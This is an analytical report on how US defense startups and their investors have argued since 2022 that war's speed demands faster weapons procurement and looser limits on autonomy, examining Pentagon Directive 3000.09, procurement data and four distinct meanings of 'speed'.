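# Speed-of-war arguments in defense-technology industry advocacy since 2022

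## Defense startups, their investors and the rules they want changed

Speed-of-war arguments are claims that future wars will move too fast for the way governments now buy and supervise weapons. Defense startups and their investors have made them since 2022, mostly in the United States. On November 17, 2026, for instance, two chief executives shared a stage at a Fortune magazine forum in Detroit. Gary Steele runs Shield AI, which makes software that flies military aircraft without a pilot, and Tyler Sweatt runs Second Front Systems, which helps get new software running on defense networks. *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) takes its headline from Sweatt, who called the Pentagon an "Industrial Age organization" and said the danger was "in the near future".

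Advocates of the speed-of-war argument claim that future wars will run at machine speed, with sensing, deciding and acting too fast for a person to follow or approve each step. They conclude that a country that buys weapons slowly, or requires a person to approve what its weapons do, will lose to one that does neither. They therefore demand faster procurement (how a government sets requirements for weapons, then contracts for, tests and fields them) and fewer limits on autonomy. Writers on autonomous weapons had earlier used the same premise to warn instead of "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene.

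### The companies and the money behind them

Anduril is the best known of the startups, and its business model explains a good deal about the speed-of-war argument. Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook, started it in 2017 with four others, three of them formerly of the data company Palantir. It sells drones, missiles, an unmanned submarine and an unmanned fighter jet called Fury, all connected by a software platform called Lattice. Defense contractors usually wait for the government to order a weapon and pay them to develop it, but Anduril develops weapons with its investors' money and then offers them for sale. According to Rumage (2026), in *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*, the company had raised more than $6 billion by April 2026 and was seeking $4 billion more, in a round led by the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and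 Thrive Capital. It expected about $4.3 billion in revenue for the year, about $1 billion in losses, and no profit until 2030, so it needs large orders fairly soon.

Palantir is older and no longer a startup, and its shares have traded publicly since 2020. It sells software that brings scattered data together in one view. Its best-known military product, the Maven Smart System, combines intelligence feeds and helps officers pick targets. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. Scale AI became known for preparing the labeled data used to train AI models, and now also sells AI tools for military planning. Helsing, started by three founders in Munich in 2021, is the European counterpart. It makes AI software for existing fighter jets and builds its own strike drones. Shield AI, Steele's company, announced on November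 5, 2026 that it was raising $2.5 billion at a valuation of $28.8 billion, partly to buy a radar maker.

The investors are venture capital firms, which put money into young companies in the hope that a few will grow enough to repay the whole fund. Founders Fund, the firm of Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel, backed Anduril from the start, and Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens is a partner there. Andreessen Horowitz runs an investment practice called American Dynamism for companies that serve what it considers the national interest, including defense companies. General Catalyst has invested in both Anduril and Helsing. Many of the people who make the speed argument in public have worked for or invested in each other's companies.

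On the second demand, autonomy, these people tend to be more careful than their critics suggest. Anduril's founders wrote in a 2018 op-ed that no machine should decide to take a human life without human direction, and warned that authoritarian states might show no such restraint. Luckey told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the real choice is "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", and gave the landmine as an example of a dumb weapon because it cannot tell a tank from a school bus. According to Rumage, Luckey also said that Anduril's weapons have a kill switch. The founders oppose a rule that would hold American weapons back while a rival's go ahead, but they do not call for abolishing human control in these statements.

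### Why 2022

Anduril and Palantir were selling to the Pentagon well before 2022, but for years a large part of Silicon Valley did not want to work on weapons. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to find people and objects in drone video with AI, and Google did not renew the contract. Many venture funds could not invest in weapons because their agreements with their own backers prohibited it.

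Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and cheap drones became very important in the war. *Silicon Valley startups are invading the military market* (Mathews, 2024) describes two founders, both Navy veterans, who had sold a restaurant-technology company to DoorDash a few days before the invasion. One of them immediately began working on training software for Ukrainian soldiers, and later both were building a gun turret that uses computer vision to shoot down drones. The other, Steven Simoni, told Mathews that venture firms were amending the agreements that had kept them out of weapons, or interpreting them more loosely. New money explicitly intended for defense also became available. Andreessen Horowitz had launched American Dynamism in January 2022, and that June a group of NATO countries set up a €1 billion fund for startups whose work had military uses.

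The war that began in 2022 gave executives an example to point to, but the investment boom came later. Startups in drones, aerospace and satellites raised more than $2 billion in 2022 and a little over $1 billion in 2023, when funding fell in most sectors, according to Crunchbase figures that Mathews gives. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, venture investors put a record $37.9 billion into defense technology across 269 deals, according to PitchBook data that Osmonbekov cites. PitchBook's category is broader, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but investment clearly rose.

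### How the Pentagon buys weapons

A purchase traditionally begins with a requirement, a document in which a military service sets out what a weapon must do, such as how far it must fly and what it must carry. The service then asks for money in a budget that Congress may not pass for another year or two. If nobody wrote a requirement for a startup's finished product, the startup may have no buyer even when people in the military like the product. The Pentagon's leaders partly conceded this complaint in August 2025, when they ordered an end to the process that vetted requirements across all the services.

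The two main types of defense contract divide risk differently. Suppose everyone expects a new drone to cost $100 million to develop. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the company's allowable costs and adds a fee, perhaps $8 million. If the work ends up costing $150 million, the government pays $158 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the company would lose $42 million. Luckey argues that cost-plus contracts pay the prime contractors, the few large firms such as Lockheed Martin that lead major weapons programs, whether or not the product is any good. He has a point, but cost-plus contracts exist because few sensible companies will name a firm price for something nobody has built before. Boeing did so for the KC-46 tanker aircraft and has lost more than $7 billion on it.

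Weapons testing has two stages. Developmental tests show engineers whether a weapon meets its specifications. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions against an opponent trying to defeat it. A major program cannot legally move to full-rate production until it completes operational testing, which an independent Pentagon office oversees. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half.

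The stage that startups complain about most lies between the prototype and the production contract, a stretch that people in the business call the valley of death. The Pentagon can pay for a prototype fairly quickly out of research money. Buying the same thing in quantity usually takes a program of record, a standing line in the budget, and that sends everyone back to the requirement and to Congress. A prime contractor can live off its other programs in the meantime. A startup that has spent its investors' money on development may simply run out. Even a favored project can wait a long time: Maven began in 2017, and the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a program of record only in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. (Maven was earning large contracts well before then, so the lack of a budget line is not always fatal.)

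In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that major weapons programs took over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and it expected that average to rise. In Detroit, Steele contrasted this with a Shield AI jet that the company expects to fly within two years of its conception.

The government mostly agrees with the startups on procurement. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single "direct reporting" manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). That autumn, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force used almost exactly the startups' language, saying the task force would not put up with a "slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat was "fast-moving" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A November memo targeted the long approvals for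 buying anti-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The most ambitious change is a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30. Under an internal timetable that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, officials are to confer with Congress about the command's buying powers by the end of December 2026, and the command is to start work by October 2027. If Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate existing powers instead, according to the memo.

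Some of these documents carry the letterhead of the Department of War, a name the Department of Defense has also used for itself since September 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the name as a secondary designation under an executive order.

### Human control and Directive 3000.09

In debates about autonomy, a human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each engagement, and *on the loop* when a person supervises the weapon and can stop it. For example, if a ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles, a sailor in the loop authorizes fire at each missile, while a sailor on the loop switches the gun to automatic and watches, ready to switch it off.

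The Pentagon uses neither phrase in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It first issued the policy in 2012, and the latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The policy's central term is "autonomous weapon system", meaning one that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, maps the everyday phrases onto the official categories roughly as follows.

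| The person's role | Pentagon category | Special senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop: chooses the target or specific group of targets | Semi-autonomous | No |
| On the loop: can step in and stop an engagement | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, except for some defensive and non-lethal uses |
| Neither chooses nor supervises | Autonomous without supervision | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses |

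Nothing in the table is forbidden. The directive generally requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon never defined "appropriate". The objection is fair, because a commander who decides when, where and against what kind of target to release an autonomous weapon could arguably satisfy the rule without approving any individual shot. The directive's text does not require a human in the loop, yet a Defense Department official said in June 2026 that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

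Under the directive, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They must check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask for instructions. They also need a legal review and evidence from realistic tests. If the developer later changes the algorithms or the intended targets enough to fall outside the original approval, the reviews start over. That rule gives companies that update their software every few weeks reason to worry about repeated reviews.

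The senior review does not apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A similar exemption covers the defense of deployed drones and unmanned vessels. The targets must be materiel, such as incoming missiles or drones, not people, and the systems still go through testing and the ordinary approvals. The exemption matters a great deal for the speed argument because it already covered the plainest case of machine speed, a swarm of missiles closing on a ship. For everything else, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

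*Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) judged that the 2023 version of the directive clarified the older policy more than it changed it, and Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. The reviews don't cover early research and experiments. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews, so it is hard for outsiders to know whether they have ever delayed a useful weapon. Neither the industry nor the directive's defenders therefore have public proof of how much time it adds or how many problems it catches.

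The directive is also due for replacement. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no new public text seems to have appeared by early December. The 2023 version is therefore still the best guide to the rules, though it may be incomplete because the memorandum also promised a classified annex. The new version may not be looser. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that people can monitor and correct, and the CSIS analysts want the updated directive to cover targeting software as well as the drones that carry out the strike.

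Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to warn that a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He cited the risks of friendly fire, civilian deaths, and host countries withdrawing the use of their bases after an accident. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was calmer and told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. Applying the rules also takes staff, and the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to Government Accountability Office findings covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

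Congress may write some of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons into law. A defense secretary can rewrite or waive a directive, but would need Congress to change a statute. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons over the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate's draft defense bill would make some of the directive's testing requirements law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. It would also bar the military from planning attacks with AI unless "appropriate levels of human judgment" are part of the process, but, like the directive, it doesn't define that phrase. Lawmakers were still weighing safeguards in late October, according to Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

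## Four meanings of speed in arguments about future war

The industry's demands for faster procurement and fewer limits on autonomy both depend on the claim that war is getting faster. People who make that claim usually mean one of four things by it, and they often switch between them without saying so.

| Speed | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement speed | a sensor picks up an incoming missile or drone | the defender hits it, or it gets through | Seconds, sometimes minutes |
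| Targeting speed | an analyst or a program detects a possible target | a commander approves a strike on it | Minutes to hours |
| Adaptation speed | the enemy finds a way to defeat a weapon | a fix reaches the troops | Days to weeks |
| Procurement speed | a military decides that it needs a weapon | troops have it in useful numbers | Years |

George and Schimpf (2025), in *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril*, touched on all four in one conversation. David George is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Anduril. On engagement speed, Schimpf described soldiers who have minutes to respond to several drones flying at them, and said automation is unavoidable there because "the timelines are too short, and the urgency is too high". On targeting speed, Schimpf praised Palantir's work in Ukraine, saying that the process of spotting something that looks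 like a tank in a satellite image and deciding whether it is a legitimate target had become "streamlined and compressed and much, much faster". On procurement speed, Schimpf complained that a new missile takes "about 12 years to go from concept through to fielding".

Anduril made the case for adaptation speed most plainly in May 2024, when it announced a family of jammers called Pulsar. In *Anduril Announces Pulsar Family of AI-Enabled EW Systems*, published in Microwave Journal, the company said that in Ukraine, updates to electronic warfare equipment, which jams or deceives radios and radars, now came over "weeks, days or even hours".

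### One drone attack, timed four ways

If a base's radar picks up forty attack drones 15 kilometers away, flying at 180 kilometers per hour, the base has five minutes before they arrive. One crew approving forty shots one after another would have less than seven and a half seconds for each, because the interceptors also need time to fly out. Schimpf said that such a crew is often three people, one on the radar, one on the camera and one on the trigger, and that they lose time coordinating. Software that merged the radar and camera pictures and proposed a target for each interceptor would help.

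After the raid, the base's commander wants to hit the launch site. Analysts trace the flight paths back, search satellite images and find two trucks with launch rails beside a barn. Someone has to check that these are the right trucks and that nobody lives in the barn, and then a commander has to approve the strike. If the trucks will drive off in an hour, a fifty-minute image search leaves ten minutes for the checks. Software that cuts the search to five minutes leaves fifty-five. Faster targeting software can therefore give people more time to think, as long as the commander doesn't use all the time saved to strike sooner.

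Two days later the drones come back, and the base's jammers have no effect because the enemy has moved the control link to a different radio frequency. Engineers record the new signal, write a countermeasure, test it and send it to every jammer, which takes a week. Nobody in this process makes a decision in seconds, but until the update arrives the jammers are useless against these drones, however quickly they react.

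Speed can also mean how quickly the military gets a new weapon. If the enemy brings in drones too fast for the base's interceptors to catch, the base needs a new interceptor. Getting one normally takes years, though the Army recently showed that part of the process can go much faster. Merops is a truck-mounted system that launches small interceptor drones, and Ukraine had already used it against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that fly into their targets and explode. *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds* (Altman, 2026) reports Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll's testimony that the Army bought 13,000 of the interceptors within about eight days of the start of the 2026 war with Iran. Driscoll said that a purchase under the Army's old process went through 16 steps and could take two to seven years, and that any of the bodies involved could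 veto it and send it back to the start.

The impressive eight-day figure covers only the Army's purchase of an existing product. It excludes the time the maker spent developing Merops and the time needed to deliver it. A defense official told the defense publisher Janes that more than 20 Merops systems were in the region and that they were working within two weeks of the first Iranian counter-strikes. *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026), an article from the Army's own acquisition office, reports that an earlier deal for a loan of Merops and two other kinds of drone took 48 hours to agree and about 90 days to deliver in full. The next interceptor is on a separate schedule. On June 23, 2026, the Army held an industry day to open a program for a low-cost interceptor of its own, according to C4ISRNET's *Video shows a Ukrainian unit running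 down a Russian Shahed* (2026).

### Why one speed does not imply another

The four speeds are logically independent. The Navy's Phalanx gun can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot, but it spent most of the 1970s in development and testing and entered service only in 1980. The Army bought the Merops drone interceptor system in eight days, but a person may still fly the interceptors. An Army photograph in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat* shows a team chief in Poland calling to the pilot that the system is ready for launch. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, judged that military drones in general still need a lot of pilot involvement. Merops interceptors can also fly autonomously, so the purchase would have taken just as long whichever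 way the Army meant to fly them.

A fast launch does not always require a fast decision to strike. Anduril's Roadrunner-M, an interceptor with two small jet engines, can loiter and fly home if it isn't used, according to TWZ's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover*. A crew could launch it on a vague radar contact and decide afterward whether to strike.

Arguing from one meaning of speed to another therefore requires an extra premise. To argue from engagement speed to faster procurement, an advocate has to show that the military lacks weapons that react in time, or is running out of them, and that slow buying is the reason rather than, say, a shortage of factories. To argue from engagement speed to fewer human approvals, the advocate has to show that approval takes longer than the attack allows and that the machine will choose well enough without it. That argument may work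 for the forty drones, but it doesn't work for the trucks beside the barn, where the commander had most of an hour. Procurement speed doesn't obviously support fewer approvals, because buying a drone in six months instead of six years doesn't change who should approve its shots.

High engagement speed can even make adaptation harder. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted an automated shield against ballistic missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and justified the automation by how quickly the system would have to decide. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project and published a series of objections, which Lindsay revisits in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. One was that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field, sometimes by programmers who arrive on Navy ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to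 90 minutes would be over before anyone could fix anything. (Lindsay also jokes that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away. As a claim about engagement speed this is wrong, since Phalanx has worked that way for decades. As a claim about whole wars it has held up better.)

Parnas's point is awkward for advocates who expect short wars and also stress adaptation. Modern War Institute's *Fighting for Seconds* predicts that wars may be decided in months or weeks, operations in days or hours, and commanders' decisions in seconds. Schimpf, by contrast, told George that the United States uses up its key munitions in about eight days in war games, so it has to prepare for a long fight. Weekly adaptation is useful only in a war that lasts many weeks. Ukraine's war has lasted for years, so it is good evidence that adaptation matters but not that wars are becoming short.

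### When slow buying makes fast weapons obsolete

Adaptation gives advocates the best way to connect the different kinds of speed. Suppose the enemy finds a new way to defeat a jammer every *T* weeks, and the defender needs *A* weeks to field a fix. If each change disables the jammer completely until the fix arrives, the jammer works for a fraction (*T* − *A*) / *T* of the time, or never if *A* is at least *T*. If the enemy changes something every four weeks, the jammer works three quarters of the time when a fix takes one week. It never works when a fix takes six weeks, because the enemy has changed something again before the fix arrives. The formula does not include how fast the jammer reacts to a signal. The model is crude, since a real countermeasure usually weakens a weapon rather than disabling it, but it shows how a weapon that reacts very fast can still be useless if fixes take too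 long.

Procurement matters here if each fix counts as a new purchase. A fix that needs its own contract, budget line and approvals takes months or years, so if countermeasures change weekly, the troops' fixes will always be out of date. This is a good argument, and much better than one based on the speed of missiles.

It supports something narrower than faster procurement in general, though. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Reveals ‘Pulsar’ family of AI-Learning Electronic Warfare Systems*, Sam El-Akkad, who ran the Pulsar business at Anduril, described the old way of meeting a new threat as "you buy another box". Anduril's alternative is to keep the hardware and change the software. A government that spent eight years buying such a jammer could still update it every week if the contract allowed updates and someone could test them quickly. If a government instead bought a jammer in eight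 days that only the maker could modify, it might have to wait on the maker for every change. For software, the terms of the contract and the capacity to test may matter more than the date of the first purchase.

How quickly companies can adapt is also less clear than the slogans suggest. El-Akkad told Breaking Defense (2024) that Pulsar could produce a tailored defense against an unfamiliar signal within hours or days, but in El-Akkad's own example, adding another company's software to Pulsar took eight months. That was a bigger job than an update, and eight months is quick for a capability that the other firm had spent ten years developing.

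Some changes need new hardware, and slow procurement is a serious problem for those. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail kilometers of thin fiber-optic cable, and a radio jammer can't disrupt that link, whatever software it runs. Nor can a software update give a propeller-driven drone a jet engine. Altman gives a reported top speed of over 280 kilometers per hour for the Merops interceptor and over 300 for Russia's jet-powered Geran-3 drone. He quotes a description of the interceptor as fast enough anyway, but the margin is clearly thin. In such cases a military has to buy something new quickly or already have several kinds of weapon in stock.

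A two-year purchase is hopeless if the enemy forces a change of hardware every month, but tolerable if that happens every three years. Advocates rarely say how often they expect such changes. Schimpf came closest to the right question when he named the pace of iteration as the biggest long-term worry for the United States, contrasting China's hundreds of hypersonic weapons tests a year with America's four. His concern is how fast engineers learn, which would be just as worrying if every weapon needed a person's approval to fire.

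### Thunderforge and "speed wins"

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach arm to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a prototype set of AI tools for military planning. Anduril and Microsoft were partners, and the American headquarters for the Pacific and Europe were to use it first. Staff officers there can spend hundreds of hours pulling data from incompatible computer systems, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). Thunderforge would summarize the data, draft plans and run war games on them. Its initial tasks included designing campaigns and allocating resources across a theater, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025).

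The people announcing Thunderforge talked about speed in at least three ways. Doug Beck, director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), said the program would help forces "plan, adapt and respond to emerging challenges at machine speed", quoted in ExecutiveGov's *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use*. Bryce Goodman, who led the program, complained of a mismatch between "the speed of modern warfare" and the military's ability to respond. Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, credited "DIU's enhanced speed" in the company's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), which probably means how quickly the unit gets technology under contract.

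In *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), Scale AI wrote that planning for a whole theater can take up to two years, and that its tools aim to test courses of action "in hours or days rather than weeks or months". Thunderforge does not work at machine speed in the strict sense, because an officer has plenty of time to read a plan that took a day to produce. None of the four meanings of speed really fits it, because planning happens before there is any particular target and normally takes months. Faster planning could still be valuable. Scale AI points out that cheap first-person-view drones spread through Ukraine faster than planners could rewrite their plans.

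However, the same document also argues that war "increasingly outpaces human reaction times", so commanders should move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Reaction time concerns engagement speed and has no bearing on a two-year plan. It is more relevant to Scale AI's other product, which monitors sensor feeds for signs of attack, for instance around a carrier group in a crowded strait. The proposed change may also be smaller than it sounds, because part of the document describes a commander as "on the loop" when software presents courses of action and the commander picks one, which is usually called being in the loop.

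In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, two Scale AI executives and a Marine Corps University professor made a similar jump (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer 2025). The essay, which disclosed the executives' commercial interest, predicted that AI agents would finish planning work "in seconds, rather than the traditional days and weeks". But it describes agents working through the night and officers getting the recommendations in the morning, so the people still work at an ordinary office pace. It ends by calling for new procurement processes, among other reforms, without showing that the existing ones are the obstacle. Researchers outside the companies also mix the units. Within three sentences, the summary of CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* moves from agents that act in milliseconds to staff decisions that take minutes instead of days.

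Hegseth used the slogan "Speed wins" in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, Department of War (2026), to introduce an order to measure "cycle time and adoption rates". These measures concern adaptation and procurement, although the slogan sounds like advice for combat. He used the same words about a team that removes bureaucratic barriers to AI development, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hepburn's article likewise refers to delivery "at the speed of war", then describes purchases and loans that took days or months. These slogans are reasonable for people trying to fix a slow bureaucracy, but they give no reason to let weapons fire without approval.

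### Speed and scale

Speed, or how long one task takes, is different from scale, which is how many tasks a force can handle at once. When George asked what AI would change in war, Schimpf said that it would add the most value by "dealing with the scale problem". Militaries have more sensors than people can watch, and they will soon have more drones than people can fly. Schimpf said that a Predator drone still needs someone at a joystick, but that one person should be able to send out a team of drones to find any ships in an area. If twenty drones each take two hours to search their own patch of sea, they cover twenty times as much water as one drone would in that time, even though none of them searches faster.

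A problem of scale can look like a problem of speed. If a single drone had attacked the base in the example, the crew would have had the full five minutes to decide. Because there were so many drones, it had seven and a half seconds for each. Faster software is one answer. Another is to use four crews, which would have had thirty seconds for each drone, and a third is to have one officer approve fire at the whole group. Price also matters. Driscoll's case for Merops was largely that an interceptor costs about $15,000 and a Shahed $30,000 to $50,000. At that price, 13,000 interceptors cost roughly $195 million, so the Army can afford to use many of them against a large raid.

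The same confusion affects targeting. Suppose a team of reviewers has ten hours a day to review ten proposed targets, or an hour for each. If new software proposes a hundred targets, the team has six minutes for each, even though the enemy may be moving no faster than before. Someone will probably then say that people have become too slow for modern war. But unlike the crew at the base, who could not choose to face fewer drones, the commander could restore the full hour by assigning more reviewers or striking fewer targets.

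## The argument for faster procurement

Defense executives who testify before Congress talk far more about contracts and factories than about combat at machine speed. Schimpf (2023) told a House subcommittee that Anduril was developing cheap autonomous systems that it could produce in large numbers "within 18-24 months", and asked for production contracts big enough to make companies compete for them. Put together from Schimpf's testimony and similar texts, the argument runs roughly like this:

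1. A major war could be decided with the weapons on hand when it starts, and the technology in those weapons now changes every few months or years.
2. The United States takes too long to buy weapons, so its forces would start that war with old ones, and too few of them.
3. Rivals such as China and Russia field new weapons sooner.
4. The government should therefore shorten contracting, testing and oversight, and buy more from new companies.

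The conclusion also depends on contracting, testing and oversight being the main causes of delay, which advocates tend to take for granted. If a weapon is late because its engine doesn't work, signing the contract sooner won't help much.

### The letter, the essay and the treatise

In June 2023, eight venture investors and five company executives sent an open letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The signers included Schimpf, Trae Stephens of Founders Fund and the head of Palantir's government business. They argued that the Pentagon was held back by its inability to buy finished commercial products in quantity and keep improving them, and no longer by the time needed to develop technology. They endorsed the proposals of an Atlantic Council commission led by two former Pentagon officials, including more than $20 billion in additional money for buying weapons rather than researching them.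 They also wanted a $250 million fund for products that had done well in military exercises, and fewer special accounting rules on contracts below $100 million.

*America Isn’t Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Milley and Schmidt, 2024) made the case to a wider audience. Mark Milley was the top US military officer until 2023, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invests in defense companies, as the essay disclosed. They complained of "ten-year procurement cycles" that tie the military to a technology long after it is outdated, and recommended shorter contracts with more suppliers. Five large contractors received over 30 percent of Pentagon contract money in 2022, while venture-backed companies received less than 1 percent in 2023. Milley and Schmidt thought the shares should be much more equal. The figures alone don't establish this, because some contract money goes to very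 expensive products, such as submarines, that a startup making small drones can't supply.

The most sweeping version of the argument comes from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He published *The Defense Reformation*, a treatise with 18 theses, in October 2024 and later attached it to his testimony before the Senate Armed Services Committee (Sankar, 2025). Sankar traces the trouble to a 1993 dinner at which the defense secretary told the heads of the big contractors that they would not all survive the end of the Cold War. By his account, 51 contractors then consolidated into five, and companies that also sold to civilians, such as Chrysler and Ford, left the business. Defense specialists' share of spending on major weapons rose from 6 percent before the Berlin Wall fell to 86 percent now.

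Sankar calls the result a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. A company that wrote overly detailed requirements and took two years to approve a budget would lose to competitors, but the Pentagon has none. Sankar therefore wants to create competition inside the government. He would have several programs work on the same problem at once, and he would give the combatant commands, the headquarters that run wars, perhaps 5 percent of the budget to buy things the services had not bought for them. Officials could move money between projects in two months instead of two years. He would keep cost-plus contracts for aircraft carriers and little else.

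Sankar's best example is SpaceX, which spent about $400 million developing a rocket that NASA estimated would have cost $4 billion by the traditional route. That estimate makes the example unusually good evidence. Other numbers in the treatise are less accurate. The defense budget fell by about a third after the Cold War, but Sankar wrote that the government cut defense spending by 67 percent, which is closer to the cut in weapons purchases.

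None of these texts includes a proposal for less operational testing. Sankar (2024) came closest, in an earlier statement to a House committee, by recommending that the military "field-to-learn", which means giving software to troops early, watching what breaks and fixing it. Sankar also wanted simpler security approvals for software. Schimpf called in testimony for contests between real products in place of written proposals, which would arguably mean more and earlier testing.

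### Why old requirements matter

The advocates disagree about what kind of war to prepare for. Schimpf argued that buying cheap weapons now would deter an enemy who might otherwise strike before American industry could mobilize. Milley and Schmidt imagined Taiwan and its allies having to hit a huge number of Chinese landing craft in a very short time. Both scenarios depend on the stock of weapons on the first day. But Sankar wrote that "stockpiles are irrelevant", because Ukraine used up ten years' production of munitions in ten weeks of fighting and after that depended on what factories could make. That may be true of a war that lasts for years, but a three-week war over Taiwan would depend almost entirely on the stockpile.

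Slow procurement is a problem in either kind of war, though, because it fills the stockpile with weapons designed for outdated needs. If troops get a weapon 12 years after its program starts, one that arrives in 2026 reflects what planners wanted in 2014, when few of them were worrying about $500 drones. Milley and Schmidt reported that a team of ten such drones could immobilize a $10 million Russian tank. With a three-year process, the weapon arriving in 2026 would reflect what planners knew in 2023, when these drones were already widespread in Ukraine. Programs can revise their requirements along the way, but late revisions are a common cause of delay.

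### What the 12-year average covers

The best evidence that American procurement is slow comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has no financial stake in weapons sales. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that programs take an average of just over 12 years from their start to initial operational capability, when some units have the weapon and can use and maintain it. An Army Times (2026) headline misreported this total as a delay, describing the programs as 12 years behind schedule.

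The 43 programs that had already reached that point took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not reached it and expected to take 149 months, a little over 12 years. The headline figure therefore appears to describe those 17 programs, which makes it partly a forecast, and probably an optimistic one. It leaves out six programs so delayed that they had no new date, and eight others had postponed tests or production decisions without changing the date that depends on them.

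The 12-year average covers only very large programs, which cost more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy. They include aircraft carriers, ballistic missile submarines and satellites, along with a few big unmanned aircraft such as the Navy's MQ-25 tanker. A nuclear submarine would take many years under any rules. Small drones and most software fall well below the threshold, so the average doesn't measure how long the Pentagon takes to buy what most startups make. It is good evidence that the system for big weapons is slow, but startups often cite it as if it applied to the whole system.

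GAO does agree with the startups that one important cause is setting requirements years in advance. Programs then measure themselves against those requirements, so they can end up delivering something expensive and obsolete. The Army spent over seven years on the M-10 Booker, a light tank, before canceling it. An Air Force official recommended canceling the control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. But GAO also blames immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, which are engineering problems that a faster contracting office would not have solved.

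### Do rivals buy faster?

Milley and Schmidt wrote that America's adversaries are ahead in many ways. They pointed to Russia's increase in drone production and to DJI, a Chinese company with about 70 percent of the world market for commercial drones. They also thought China's authoritarian system helps its military push changes through.

None of this shows that China or Russia has a faster procurement system. DJI won its market by selling to hobbyists, farmers and film crews. Russia raised its drone output under wartime pressure that American program managers don't face. A comparison with GAO's figure would require the average time from the start of a Chinese program to the first equipped unit, which China does not publish. China has also removed a number of generals and arms-industry executives in corruption cases since 2023, so its purchasing presumably has problems too. Milley and Schmidt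 themselves wrote that no country had yet begun to produce the hardware for robot weapons at scale.

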